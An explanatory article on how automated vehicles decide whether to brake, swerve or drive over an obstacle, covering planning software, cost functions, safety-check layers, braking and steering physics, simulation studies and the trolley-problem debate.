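# Brake, Swerve or Drive Over: How Automated Vehicles Choose the Least Harmful Response to an Obstacle

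## What choice does the vehicle face, and how does it make one?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without human supervision. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and stay ready to take over. Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox run robotaxis on automated driving systems. Like any other vehicle, an automated vehicle will sometimes meet an obstacle it may be unable to avoid. Its response can endanger the people inside, the traffic behind, or whoever is in the space it steers into, and engineers have to decide beforehand how the software chooses a response.

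A car is driving itself along a motorway at 90 km/h when a crate falls from a truck and lands 35 m ahead. At 25 m per second, the car will reach the crate in 1.4 seconds. Another car follows close behind. There may be a motorcyclist in the next lane, but the sensors have detected something only briefly between two other vehicles.

The car can brake in lane, as hard as the situation requires. Thirty-five metres is marginal for a full stop even on dry asphalt, so the car may still hit the crate, though at a lower speed. It may also be hit from behind. In San Francisco on 28 April 2024, the software of a Zoox test vehicle with a safety driver aboard wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard. A motorcyclist riding between the lanes ran into the back of the vehicle, according to a report on the website of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

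The vehicle can also swerve, which means steering around the obstacle at short notice, with or without braking, usually into another lane or onto the shoulder. The space it would move into is called the escape path. If a motorcyclist is there, swerving shifts the danger from occupants protected by the vehicle's body to someone without that protection. Even an empty shoulder can be dangerous. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists hazards a car may meet when it leaves the road: changing surfaces, reduced control, rollover and further obstacles. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate.

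The vehicle can also drive over the crate, which means hitting it or passing above or through it without braking fully or swerving. This avoids the risks that braking and swerving pose to the driver behind and the possible motorcyclist, but the outcome depends on what the crate holds. An empty crate may splinter under the bumper, while one full of machine parts could wreck the steering or throw heavy debris into the traffic behind.

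These responses can be combined. A car can slow to half its speed and then steer, or brake until the last moment and hit the crate at 40 km/h. The software compares a large set of trajectories, each of which is a planned path with the speed at each point on it.

### From sensor data to a trajectory

The usual design is a chain of modules. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich (Geisslinger, 2024), lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control. Zoox (2026) lists the same modules for its robotaxi but adds localization, which works out where the vehicle is, at the start.

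Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the shape of the crate, radar gives its speed, and cameras provide most of the evidence about what it is. The software then assigns each object to a class. Its training data contains many cars, cyclists and pedestrians but few crates, and the sensors can show how big a crate is but not how heavy.

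Prediction estimates where everything will be in the next few seconds. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything, everywhere, all at once*, an older account, describes how the Zoox software does this. The system draws the scene as a bird's-eye image with about 60 layers, one of which might mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. A neural network uses this image to predict a set of possible paths for every moving road user, with a probability for each path, up to about eight seconds ahead. The system repeats the calculation every tenth of a second, so a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h gets a new forecast every 2.5 m, or about fourteen before it reaches the crate.

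This kind of forecast doesn't account for how other people react to what the vehicle does. The motorcyclist may brake if the car starts to move across, but the driver behind may not. When Amazon Science described the system, Zoox engineers were therefore building a version that let the planner test an action and get a forecast of how others would respond.

Next, the vehicle plans its path, often by generating many candidate trajectories from its current position. Some go straight while braking hard, and others bend left or right by various amounts. The planner discards those the tyres could not deliver, scores the rest, and picks the best. The control system converts the first part of that trajectory into steering and brake commands, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data. If the next scan shows a rider's helmet in the adjacent lane, the planner can abandon the swerve it chose a tenth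 of a second earlier, but only while the car still has the room and grip to come back.

### Where a rule about harm can sit

Engineers can put a rule such as "do not hit a person to avoid a box" at several points in this chain, and where they put it affects what it can do.

The simplest method is a fixed emergency routine. When a collision looks imminent, a separate piece of code takes over and carries out one set action, typically full braking in lane. Such a routine is quick and easy to test, but it ignores most of the scene, so it will brake for a crate whether the car behind is 5 m or 50 m away.

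A rule can instead be a constraint, a condition that every acceptable trajectory must meet. The basic constraint in Geisslinger is that the area the vehicle occupies must lie in free space at every moment of the plan. Further constraints cover the vehicle's physics and traffic law. Constraints suit prohibitions, but if every remaining trajectory touches something, none meets the free-space constraint and the planner has no trajectory to return. The designers must therefore specify in advance which constraint can be relaxed, or provide an emergency routine.

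The third place is the cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a score so that the vehicle can pick the lowest. Geisslinger writes the standard form as a weighted sum:

J_total(u) = w₁J₁(u) + w₂J₂(u) + … + wₙJₙ(u)

Here u is the trajectory, each J measures one undesirable property of it, and each w sets how much that property matters. One common term is the square of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), summed over the manoeuvre. Another is the squared distance from the centre of the lane, summed in the same way. Others penalise departures from the desired speed or closeness to obstacles.

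In the crate example, the jerk term penalizes hard braking and swerving, while the lane term penalizes only swerving. If the weights suit everyday driving and the penalty for touching the crate is mild, driving straight on could get the lowest score. A safety term that measures only the distance to the nearest object has a worse fault, because it rates a near miss with the crate the same as a near miss with the motorcyclist. For the sum to reflect harm, someone has to add a harm term, estimate the harm to each person involved, and choose a weight for the term.

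Finally, the rule may not exist as a separate component. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns sensor input into driving commands, and anything it has learned about harm is spread across its parameters. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has defended this design. Teslarati reported that he described self-driving cars as constantly facing "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, and argued that a network trained on human driving learns human values. He used the puddle example again in a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*.

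The argument is plausible for puddles, because human drivers pass thousands of them with time to choose, and the recordings show what they prefer. It is less plausible for a crate at 35 m. Such scenes are rare in any driving record, and Geisslinger cites studies in which people in critical situations panic and act on instinct. A network that copies them would learn their reflexes, which may not match what the same people would want on reflection.

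Training need not rely on imitation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the driving model receives rewards or penalties for its actions. These rewards and penalties reintroduce explicit rules. If striking a simulated motorcyclist carries a larger penalty than striking a simulated crate, somebody chose that difference, and it works much like a weight in a cost function.

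### Learned models and the layers that check them

Most systems that developers described in 2025 and 2026 combine these options. Learned models generate proposed maneuvers, and a separate safeguard is meant to catch errors.

Waymo uses a large learned model to perceive the scene, predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories. The fast part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data. The slow part, which links images with language, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside clear lanes, where the car should turn around or take another route. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer is also AI-based,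 so the system is not neatly divided into learned driving and hand-written safety code.

Zoox goes further in separating the collision check from the main system. The check uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) called the arrangement "genuinely unusual". A mistake in the main system's perception, such as missing a crate, therefore need not affect the check.

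The chipmaker NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a safety-certified perception and planning stack in its DRIVE AV software. NVIDIA announced that a version of this runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it serves as driver assistance. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, splits the work by speed. A fast layer handles steering and braking dozens of times a second, while a slower one, which the company's chief executive announced in January 2026, is meant to interpret context (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

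Tesla takes the opposite approach and uses a single network, a design that companies still disagree about. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but Mobileye's chief technology officer and chief executive make a related point about rare, safety-critical scenarios, which include the crate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Driving The Long Tail* that adding data and computing power is too slow a way to reach very low error in such scenarios.

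A checking layer works best when a safe alternative exists. It can reject the swerve because a motorcyclist is there and the straight path because a crate is there, but the car must still follow some path. Neither Waymo's two posts nor the summary from Zoox explains how the vehicle ranks trajectories that all end in contact, and that ranking determines whether it brakes, swerves or drives over the obstacle.

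### What makes the choice hard

The shortage of time both hurries the calculation and limits which parts of the system can contribute to it. Waymo acknowledges that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control, so with 1.4 seconds left the vehicle must rely on its fast components. These are the least able to infer that a crate stamped with a potato crisp manufacturer's logo is probably light.

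Those components rely on uncertain labels. Hölzer points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are present. Small figures such as children are also harder for the sensors to detect. A vehicle following a rule based on such facts would therefore be guessing.

Forecasts can fail too, and a wrong forecast is worse when the software gives it high confidence. Zoox recalled its software in 2025 over such a case. When the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph and another car edged out of a driveway towards its lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA. The robotaxi might then plan its path around that movement and have too little time left to avoid a crash.

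So the planner has to compare chances. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the object glimpsed in the next lane is a motorcyclist, and that hitting the crate would probably injure no one but has a small chance of causing a serious injury. No trajectory is then certain to be safe. According to Hölzer, any usable rule must settle how much moral weight to give probabilities when judging an action in advance, and how to weigh injuries of different severity against each other.

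Whatever the answer, it applies to every vehicle that runs the software. A human driver who swerves makes one decision, mostly by reflex, while an engineer who raises the weight on lane-keeping makes that decision months ahead for the whole fleet. The flaw behind the Zoox recall was present in every vehicle with that software, but by 17 April 2025 every Zoox vehicle on public roads had the corrected version.

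It also makes testing harder, because a policy for rare emergencies has little effect on average crash rates. Zoox acknowledges this limitation in its main safety measure, the estimated number of miles per collision, injury or death, and also uses a separate set of simulated collision-avoidance scenarios in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as "nominal human drivers". How demanding this standard is depends on how the nominal driver is defined, since matching an alert and skilled driver at 35 m would be an achievement but matching an average one might not be.

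### The trolley problem

A thought experiment shaped the early debate about such choices. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* (2024) credits it to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and its driver can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, and contrasted it with a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In one study that Hölzer discusses, about 90 per cent of people found it permissible to throw the switch, and about 10 per cent to push the man.

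The trolley problem adapts easily to cars. In the version in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a bicycle suddenly enters the vehicle's lane, and the alternative to hitting it is swerving into oncoming traffic. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, gathered 40 million responses to similar dilemmas. For nearly as long as people have applied the problem to cars, they have disputed whether a choice between two certain outcomes is a good model for a car with a crate ahead. Evans (2025), in *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, labels the trolley years, 2014 to 2020, "old school" and asks the field to stop talking about the problem.

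## When does braking avoid the collision, and when does only steering?

The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to steer around an obstacle grows only in proportion to its speed. At low speeds, a car can therefore still avoid a collision by braking when it is too late to steer, and at high speeds the reverse is true. At 100 km/h on a dry road, there is a stretch of more than 20 m in which the car can no longer stop before the obstacle but could still swerve past it.

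### The two distances

Take a stationary obstacle and a car approaching it at speed v. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate a, it stops after v/a seconds, and its average speed in that time is v/2. Multiplying the two gives the braking distance:

d_brake = v² / (2a)

To steer past the obstacle, the car has to move sideways by some distance y before it arrives. A car that starts with no sideways motion and accelerates sideways at a constant rate a_lat covers ½ · a_lat · t² in t seconds, so the move takes √(2y/a_lat) seconds, whatever the forward speed. Meanwhile the car keeps travelling forwards at v:

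d_steer = v · √(2y / a_lat)

A car 1.8 m wide must move 1.9 m sideways to pass a 1.6 m wide obstacle directly ahead with 0.2 m to spare, so 2 m is a reasonable round value for y. Braking at 8 m/s² and a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² are plausible for an ordinary car on dry asphalt. The last two columns show the results with half as much grip.

| Speed | Braking, dry | Steering, dry | Braking, half grip | Steering, half grip |
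|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m | 9 m | 11 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m | 24 m | 18 m |
| 70 km/h | 24 m | 17 m | 47 m | 25 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m | 96 m | 35 m |
| 130 km/h | 81 m | 32 m | 163 m | 46 m |

The stopping and steering distances are equal when v = 2a · √(2y/a_lat), which is about 51 km/h on the dry road. At 100 km/h with an obstacle 30 m away, a car that brakes fully hits it at about 61 km/h, while one that swerves clears it with 5 m to spare. For the crate that landed 35 m ahead of a car doing 90 km/h, stopping takes 39 m and steering takes 22 m, so a car that brakes fully hits the crate at about 29 km/h.

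Both formulas ignore the delay before the brakes or steering respond, and at 100 km/h each tenth of a second adds 2.8 m to the distance needed. The steering formula also covers only the first 2 m of sideways movement, after which the car is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). Straightening up at the same 5 m/s² takes another 0.9 s and 2 m of width, so a swerve at this limit takes the car about 4 m to the side, more than the width of a typical lane.

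### The last point to brake and the last point to steer

The last point to brake is the shortest distance from the obstacle at which full braking still avoids the collision, and the last point to steer is the shortest distance at which steering still avoids it. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues (2014), in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, based a decision rule for a driver-assistance system on these two points. They convert each distance to a time by dividing it by the closing speed v. The last point to brake is then v/(2a) seconds from the obstacle, where a is the braking deceleration. The last point to steer is √(2y/a_lat) seconds away, plus 0.1 s for the steering to respond, where y is the sideways distance needed to clear the obstacle and a_lat is the lateral acceleration.

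In one worked example, a car that can brake at 9.81 m/s² or accelerate sideways at 7 m/s² must move 3.6 m sideways to clear an obstacle. Above 71.6 km/h, it needs less distance to steer around the obstacle than to stop. Including the 0.1 s steering delay, which that calculation omits, raises this crossover speed to about 79 km/h. The crossover speed also depends on how far the car has to move sideways and how hard it can brake and turn, so no single figure applies to every case.

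The system intervenes as late as possible so that the driver keeps the chance to act. Below the crossover speed, the car brakes at the last point to brake. Above it, the car reaches that point first, and the system has to predict there whether it will still be able to swerve at the last point to steer. Ackermann and colleagues simulated a car at 100 km/h approaching a vehicle doing 25 km/h, and limited braking to 5 m/s² to make the gap between the two points easier to see. The last point to brake came at 2.2 s and the last point to steer at 3.4 s. When a car in the left lane was travelling at 120 km/h, the system predicted that the lane would be free, so it waited and steered at 3.4 s. When that car was travelling at 150 km/h, the lane was free at 2.2 s but would not be at 3.4 s, so the system braked at 2.2 s.

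Waiting makes sense when a driver may still respond. An automated driving system has no driver to wait for, and if it coasted through those 1.2 seconds, it would lose the certainty of stopping in time and have to rely on a swerve that depends on a prediction.

### What the tyres can deliver

Braking and turning draw on the same grip. Engineers picture the limit as a friction circle:

a_brake² + a_lat² ≤ (μg)²

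Here μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². A car that brakes with all its grip has none left for turning. Because the limit is a circle, braking slightly less frees a good deal of grip for turning. If the total grip is 8 m/s², reducing braking by a tenth, to 7.2 m/s², leaves 3.5 m/s² for turning. With the same total grip, a car turning at 5 m/s² can still brake at 6.2 m/s². Real tyres follow the circle only roughly, and the four tyres carry different loads as the car pitches and leans.

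This allows the car to do something better with the crate than either formula suggests. It can brake fully for 19 m, which takes 0.9 s and brings it down from 90 to about 65 km/h, then release the brakes and use the last 16 m to move 2 m across. Had it held its speed, it would have had to start the swerve after 0.5 s. Braking first gives the sensors almost twice as long to establish whether there is a motorcyclist in the next lane. If there is, the car keeps braking and hits the crate at 29 km/h, exactly as if it had never considered swerving. (The sums ignore the moment it takes to swap one for the other.)

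In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Combined braking and steering maneuver for collision avoidance*, Lööf Wettervik and Mattsson (2025) simulated maneuvers that combine braking and steering. In one of their five scenarios, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly while another blocks the adjacent lane. Their rule-based algorithm brakes as hard as it can until a gap is due to open, then steers into it. A second algorithm samples many smooth paths and picks the one that stays furthest from everything else. Both avoided the collision wherever the car could physically follow a clear path. The two students designed every scenario to contain a way out, so the result shows that the combination can work but is little evidence of how often real traffic would allow it.

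A slippery road increases the distance needed for both braking and steering, but it affects braking more. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance and lengthens the steering distance by only 41 per cent, so the speed above which steering needs less room than braking drops from 51 to about 36 km/h. *Research on Test Scenarios and Test Design of Automatic Emergency Steering System* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) lists poor grip among the conditions in which braking takes too much room, along with high closing speed and an obstacle that only partly overlaps the car's path. The car has to know the grip before it brakes or swerves. If it overestimates the grip, it will travel too far in its own lane when braking and may slide sideways into the next lane when swerving.

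In the formulas, a vehicle's mass cancels out because a heavier car presses harder on the road and gets proportionally more grip. In practice, tyres gain grip more slowly than they gain load, and cargo stacked high raises the centre of gravity, which can make the vehicle roll over. Ignoring the suspension, a vehicle tips when its sideways acceleration exceeds g · T/(2h), where T is the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of gravity. A low car with T = 1.6 m and h = 0.55 m would need 1.45 g to tip, so its tyres slide first. A laden lorry with T = 2 m and h = 2.2 m tips at about 4.5 m/s², which is below the 5 m/s² in the table.

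Turpen (2026), in *Daimler's newest active safety tech helps big rigs avoid big crashes*, lists stopping distance among the problems of heavy trucks. Swerving is a poor alternative for them, especially with a trailer. In a quick lane change, the trailer can swing harder than the vehicle towing it, and braking hard mid-turn can make the two jackknife.

### Simulations with fewer shortcuts

In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems* (2017), Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues at Applus IDIADA, a Spanish vehicle-testing company, simulated a compact car making complete lane changes of 3.5 m at speeds from 10 to 120 km/h. They made each lane change sharper until it reached one of three limits: a peak sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², a steering-wheel angle of 160°, or a 10 cm departure from the planned path. They modelled braking as a delay of 0.065 s followed by a gradual build-up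 to a deceleration of 10 m/s².

Below 30 km/h, the car could always brake later than it could steer and still avoid the collision. Above 60 km/h, it could steer later than it could brake, even when it had to move 2 m sideways. Between those speeds, the answer depended on the offset, the sideways distance needed to clear the obstacle. At 60 km/h, with a stationary car directly ahead, the car had to start braking at least 18.2 m away or steering at least 16.8 m away. When only half the width overlapped, steering could already start later at 50 km/h, at 11.9 m compared with 13.2 m for braking. When the car ahead was moving slowly, the threshold for full overlap rose to 80 km/h, because these distances depend on closing speed.

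We can also check the simple formulas against these figures. At 60 km/h and 10 m/s², v²/(2a) gives 13.9 m, and the delay and build-up account for the other 4 m or so. The steering formula is less accurate. With 10 m/s² it gives about 10 m, but the car needed 16.8 m in the simulation because it holds its peak sideways acceleration only briefly and has to complete a whole lane change. A steady 3.7 m/s² would reproduce the simulated result, which suggests that the 5 m/s² in the table slightly underestimates the distance needed for steering.

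Steering worked poorly at very low speeds because a car at 15 km/h can't build up much sideways acceleration, however far the driver turns the wheel. In the tests with a walking pedestrian, steering could not avoid the collision below 20 or 30 km/h, depending on which part of the car's front would have struck the person. With a pedestrian running across at 8 km/h towards the middle of the car, steering failed at every speed, while full braking worked up to 40 km/h. The pedestrian was crossing from the right and the simulated car always swerved left, so both moved in the same direction.

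The accuracy of the simple steering formula depends on what the car is doing when the emergency starts. In *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023) compared four vehicle models, from a point that can accelerate sideways to a model with tyre slip and body rotation. At 50 km/h, starting straight, the point model came within 0.1 m of the detailed model. With the front wheels already turned 2° the wrong way, it was out by as much as 1.35 s. The researchers consider 0.2 s enough to change the outcome. A planner that relies on the simple formula is therefore less safe in a bend or halfway through a lane change than on a straight road.

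A driver doing 90 km/h needed to start steering 35.7 m behind a cyclist doing 20 km/h to move 3.7 m across within limits that drivers find comfortable, including one on how abruptly the sideways force builds up. The simple formula with the same peak acceleration gives about 24 m.

### How much steering adds

In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a truck pulling out at a T-junction and blocking the road. They tested 1,165 combinations of speed (30 to 72 km/h) and time to collision (a quarter of a second to almost three seconds), all on a surface with a friction coefficient of 1.0. Braking alone avoided the truck in 45 per cent of the combinations. When the planner could also steer, it avoided the truck in 81 per cent, and the mean impact speed fell from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. Letting the car drift in a deliberate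 slide made almost no difference to either figure.

The time available mattered more than the choice of strategy. With 0.7 s or less, no strategy succeeded in more than 27 per cent of cases, while with more than 1.3 s the steering strategies always succeeded. The car hit the truck but reduced the severity of the impact in only 1.9 per cent of the combinations. In the rest, it either avoided the truck or crashed hard.

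The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of steering. In the simulation, braking alone never avoided the truck above about 56 km/h. But Arab and colleagues' own stopping condition requires only a time to collision of at least v/(2μg), which is 0.85 s for a car at 60 km/h on that surface. The grid must have included cases that met this condition. If the braking baseline is too weak, the true gain is smaller than 36 percentage points. The percentages are also shares of a grid, and real emergencies aren't spread evenly over speeds and times.

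In a separate set of runs, the team fixed the time to collision at 1.0 s and varied the friction. Below a coefficient of 0.3, which lies between their values for snow (0.35) and ice (0.15), the car hit the truck at every speed they tried. According to the formulas, a car at 0.3 can move at most 1.5 m sideways in one second, and it can stop before reaching the truck only from 21 km/h or less. The lowest simulated speed was 30 km/h. Some of those collisions would be avoidable with more time, so the 0.3 limit applies only to the one-second case.

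### What the models leave out: seeing the obstacle in time

Arab and colleagues assume that the cameras and lidar have located the truck. Every formula so far depends on the same assumption, but tests of real cars suggest that detection often fails before the tyres run out of grip.

For *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove two production cars toward a stationary dummy vehicle on a Dutch test track in March 2026. Automatic emergency braking always stopped the cars below 40 km/h. It was less reliable at higher speeds, and the safety driver had to step in on four of 20 runs at up to 70 km/h. A stop from 60 km/h takes about 17 m at 8 m/s², so lack of grip does not explain the failures on a clear track with the obstacle in plain view. The car's speed had varied about six times as much in failed approaches as in successful ones. The system may have treated this variation as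 a sign that the driver was paying attention, and suppressed the braking. Steering can suppress it for the same reason. The sample is small, and because the drivers swerved away at the last safe point, some of the failures may have been late braking rather than no braking.

The adaptive cruise control on the same cars, which keeps a set distance from traffic, stopped them in nearly every run. It often began slowing gently well before the emergency system would have acted. An automated driving system also controls speed all the time, so it can gain the same advantage by slowing early, while it is still unsure what lies ahead.

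An emergency braking system that waits for stronger evidence of a threat brakes needlessly less often, but it has less distance left in which to stop. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a simulated last-resort brake that acts only after detecting a threat in several consecutive scans. With traffic crossing the vehicle's path, the system braked needlessly in 1.12 per cent of harmless cases and missed 24.2 per cent of the collisions it could have avoided. With a vehicle braking ahead in the same lane, it missed only 75 of 140,292 such collisions.

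Errors in measured distance can delay braking more than caution does. In a simulated case in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), the camera's estimate of the distance to an obstacle jumped, the software restarted its tracking of the obstacle, and braking began only about half a second before impact. At that point, a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is traveling below 29 km/h. It cannot swerve 2 m in time at any speed, because that takes 0.9 s.

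A false alarm is also worse when the car steers than when it brakes, because the car needlessly leaves a clear lane. This is one reason some engineers want vehicles never to swerve.

### What the models leave out: who is in the escape path

The steering distance is useful only if the space beside the obstacle is empty and stays empty. In a few extra runs, Arab and colleagues changed the width of the gap beside the truck. A plain swerve always worked in the wide gap and never in the narrow one. Their list of hazards includes oncoming traffic, but the simulations behind the 81 per cent figure included only the car, the truck and the road.

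Ackermann and colleagues check the next lane using radar at the rear corners of the car. They assume that the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in that lane hold a constant speed, and they allow the swerve only if there will be room to brake. This condition gives the driver behind room to brake when the car suddenly appears in front, but no time to react. At 130 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react travels 36 m before braking. The check also covers only the nearest vehicle in each direction, so it could miss a motorcyclist riding between two lanes or a cyclist on the shoulder.

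Esquer and colleagues point out that a swerve that starts too late doesn't necessarily slow the car, and that the car may then hit the obstacle with one corner, which tends to damage the car's body more than a full-width impact. In the example with 30 m available at 100 km/h, full braking removes over 60 per cent of the car's kinetic energy before the impact, while a swerve that narrowly fails to clear the obstacle removes almost none.

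### Automatic emergency steering in production cars

Carmakers have begun to sell automatic emergency steering as driver assistance. It turns the wheel by itself when the system detects a likely collision, while emergency steering support only helps a driver who has already started to steer. Xiaomi introduced emergency steering on its cars in 2025, according to 42how's *Is Xiaomi's Enhanced Safety Driving System a Game Changer?* (2025). The same update let the emergency brakes work from 1 km/h up to 135 km/h. A full stop from 135 km/h takes about 88 m, so near that speed the brakes will often only reduce the impact.

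Buyers can look up independent results for automatic braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States reported in *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in its tougher, higher-speed test. Public track results for automatic emergency steering are scarce, though Zhang and colleagues at a Chinese vehicle inspection centre have proposed scenarios and equipment for testing it on the road.

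Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the rulebook of the European safety-rating programme, now gives points for automatic steering under narrow conditions. The car must avoid the collision completely while staying in its own lane, and only obstacles that overlap the edges of its path count. The system must assess the free space in the lane, and brake or warn the driver if steering isn't feasible. Partial lane changes earn credit only if the driver starts the manoeuvre, the car supports it, and the system can assess the free space in the neighbouring lane. If the car ahead is stationary, the approaching car must also be travelling at 60 km/h or more. Euro NCAP's laboratories carry out the tests, but each manufacturer supplies the test method for its own system, which will make it hard to compare steering between cars.

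## Should the vehicle always brake in its lane?

An engineer could avoid comparing braking with steering by making the vehicle brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane whenever a collision looks unavoidable. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer in Alphabet's X division, who came close to recommending this. He said the answer to a trolley-style dilemma is "almost always" to slam on the brakes, because the software is more confident about things directly ahead and controls the car more precisely when braking than when swerving. Only "a pretty extreme situation" would change the answer, he said.

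Davnall (2019), a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that when every path ends in a collision and there is only one vehicle in the scene, braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice, whatever the car is about to hit.

### The argument for braking straight

Davnall starts with a properly serviced car that detects an obstacle inside its stopping distance. The car will hit the obstacle if it brakes in a straight line, or something else if it swerves while braking. Neither object is a vehicle on the road. In one of her examples, taken from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, three drunken pedestrians stumble in front of a car on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road, and the car can miss them only by swerving into a wall. Davnall leaves out brake failure because it is rare in modern cars and seldom comes without warning.

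The danger comes mainly from the car's momentum, so slowing down does the most to protect whoever is in its way. Davnall cites research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h.

Straight braking gives the lowest impact speed because braking and turning share the tyres' grip. Davnall adds the two forces together, which overstates how much steering reduces braking compared with the friction circle. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 10 m from an obstacle, with enough grip to brake at 8 m/s². With full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h. If it brakes 10% less hard and uses the spare grip to steer, it moves 1.6 m sideways over the same 10 m and is then travelling at about 28 km/h. Steering does raise the impact speed, as Davnall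 argues, but only by about 7 km/h in this case. The comparison also assumes that the obstacle and whatever the car would hit after swerving are equally far away. If the obstacle is a pedestrian and the car would swerve into a hedge a few metres further on, it has those extra metres to slow down.

A sharp swerve can also exceed the tyres' grip. A sliding tyre grips less well than a rolling one, so the car takes longer to slow, and it may spin and hit something side-on. The front of a car has a crumple zone that absorbs energy and a slanted bonnet that lifts a pedestrian out of the way, while the sides offer much less protection. Davnall cites D. C. Richards's estimates that a driver's risk of death at 30 mph (48 km/h) is 3 per cent in a frontal impact and 25 per cent in a side impact. At 40 mph, the risks are 17 and 85 per cent.

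A planner that discards trajectories that need more grip than the tyres have makes a skid less likely, if it estimates the grip correctly. Some engineers trust steering enough to use it as a fallback. *Dodging the Moose* (2026), which covers experiments in automated collision avoidance, describes a system that combines two planners. One calculates an optimal path. The other imitates a human reflex and is based on the sharpest swerve the car can make without braking. The software gives this second planner more weight when the first approaches the steering limits or fails to find a solution in time.

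A swerve is worth its risks only if the car knows that the object ahead is much worse to hit than the one to the side, and Davnall doubts that it can know this. People standing in a group hide one another from sensors at car height, so even a head count is unreliable. A frail person at the roadside may die in an impact that several athletic young adults would survive. No sensor can distinguish drunkenness from illness, and the car has no time to search databases before a crash, so it would have to collect personal data about everyone nearby all the time. Schoolchildren who have run into the road may also jump back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it.

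Davnall concludes that the car should brake and ignore what kind of object it will hit. On a bend it can still steer to follow its lane, because it should already be going slowly enough to have grip to spare.

She adds that other people can predict what a braking car will do and get out of its way. Her argument is most convincing in town. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a computer model of human drivers that tends to brake at lower speeds and to swerve, with or without braking, at higher speeds. If real drivers do the same, a swerve on a fast road is less surprising than Davnall suggests, though still harder to anticipate than a car slowing in its lane.

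The rule also suits mass production, because designers need a policy they can defend before they know the details of any crash, so they cannot defend a swerve on the grounds that it happened to turn out well.

### When there is a way out

These premises cover only cases in which both paths end in a collision, so they do not apply to a car at 100 km/h that is too close to stop but has an empty lane beside it. Steering can avoid the collision there, as it often did in Arab and colleagues' simulations of a blocked junction.

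Davnall nevertheless extends her conclusion to a case that looks like this one, in which an empty car is travelling along a flat, straight road with flat verges when the only person nearby steps out in front of it. She argues that before swerving, the car would have to be sure that it could steer sharply enough, that the grip was even, and that the verge had no hidden bump or ditch. Few stretches of road would meet all these conditions, so she concludes that the car should brake and hit the pedestrian as slowly as it can.

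When braking is sure to end in a collision, requiring certainty that a swerve will succeed is too strict. Suppose full braking would cut the impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h, while a swerve without any braking has an 80 per cent chance of missing the pedestrian and otherwise hits them at 50 km/h. According to the figures Davnall quotes, a collision at 50 km/h is about five times as dangerous as one at 30 km/h, but the swerve fails only one time in five, so the two options are roughly equal in risk. With a better chance of missing, or with some braking during the swerve, steering is safer for the pedestrian. The car is empty, so swerving into a ditch would not injure any occupants.

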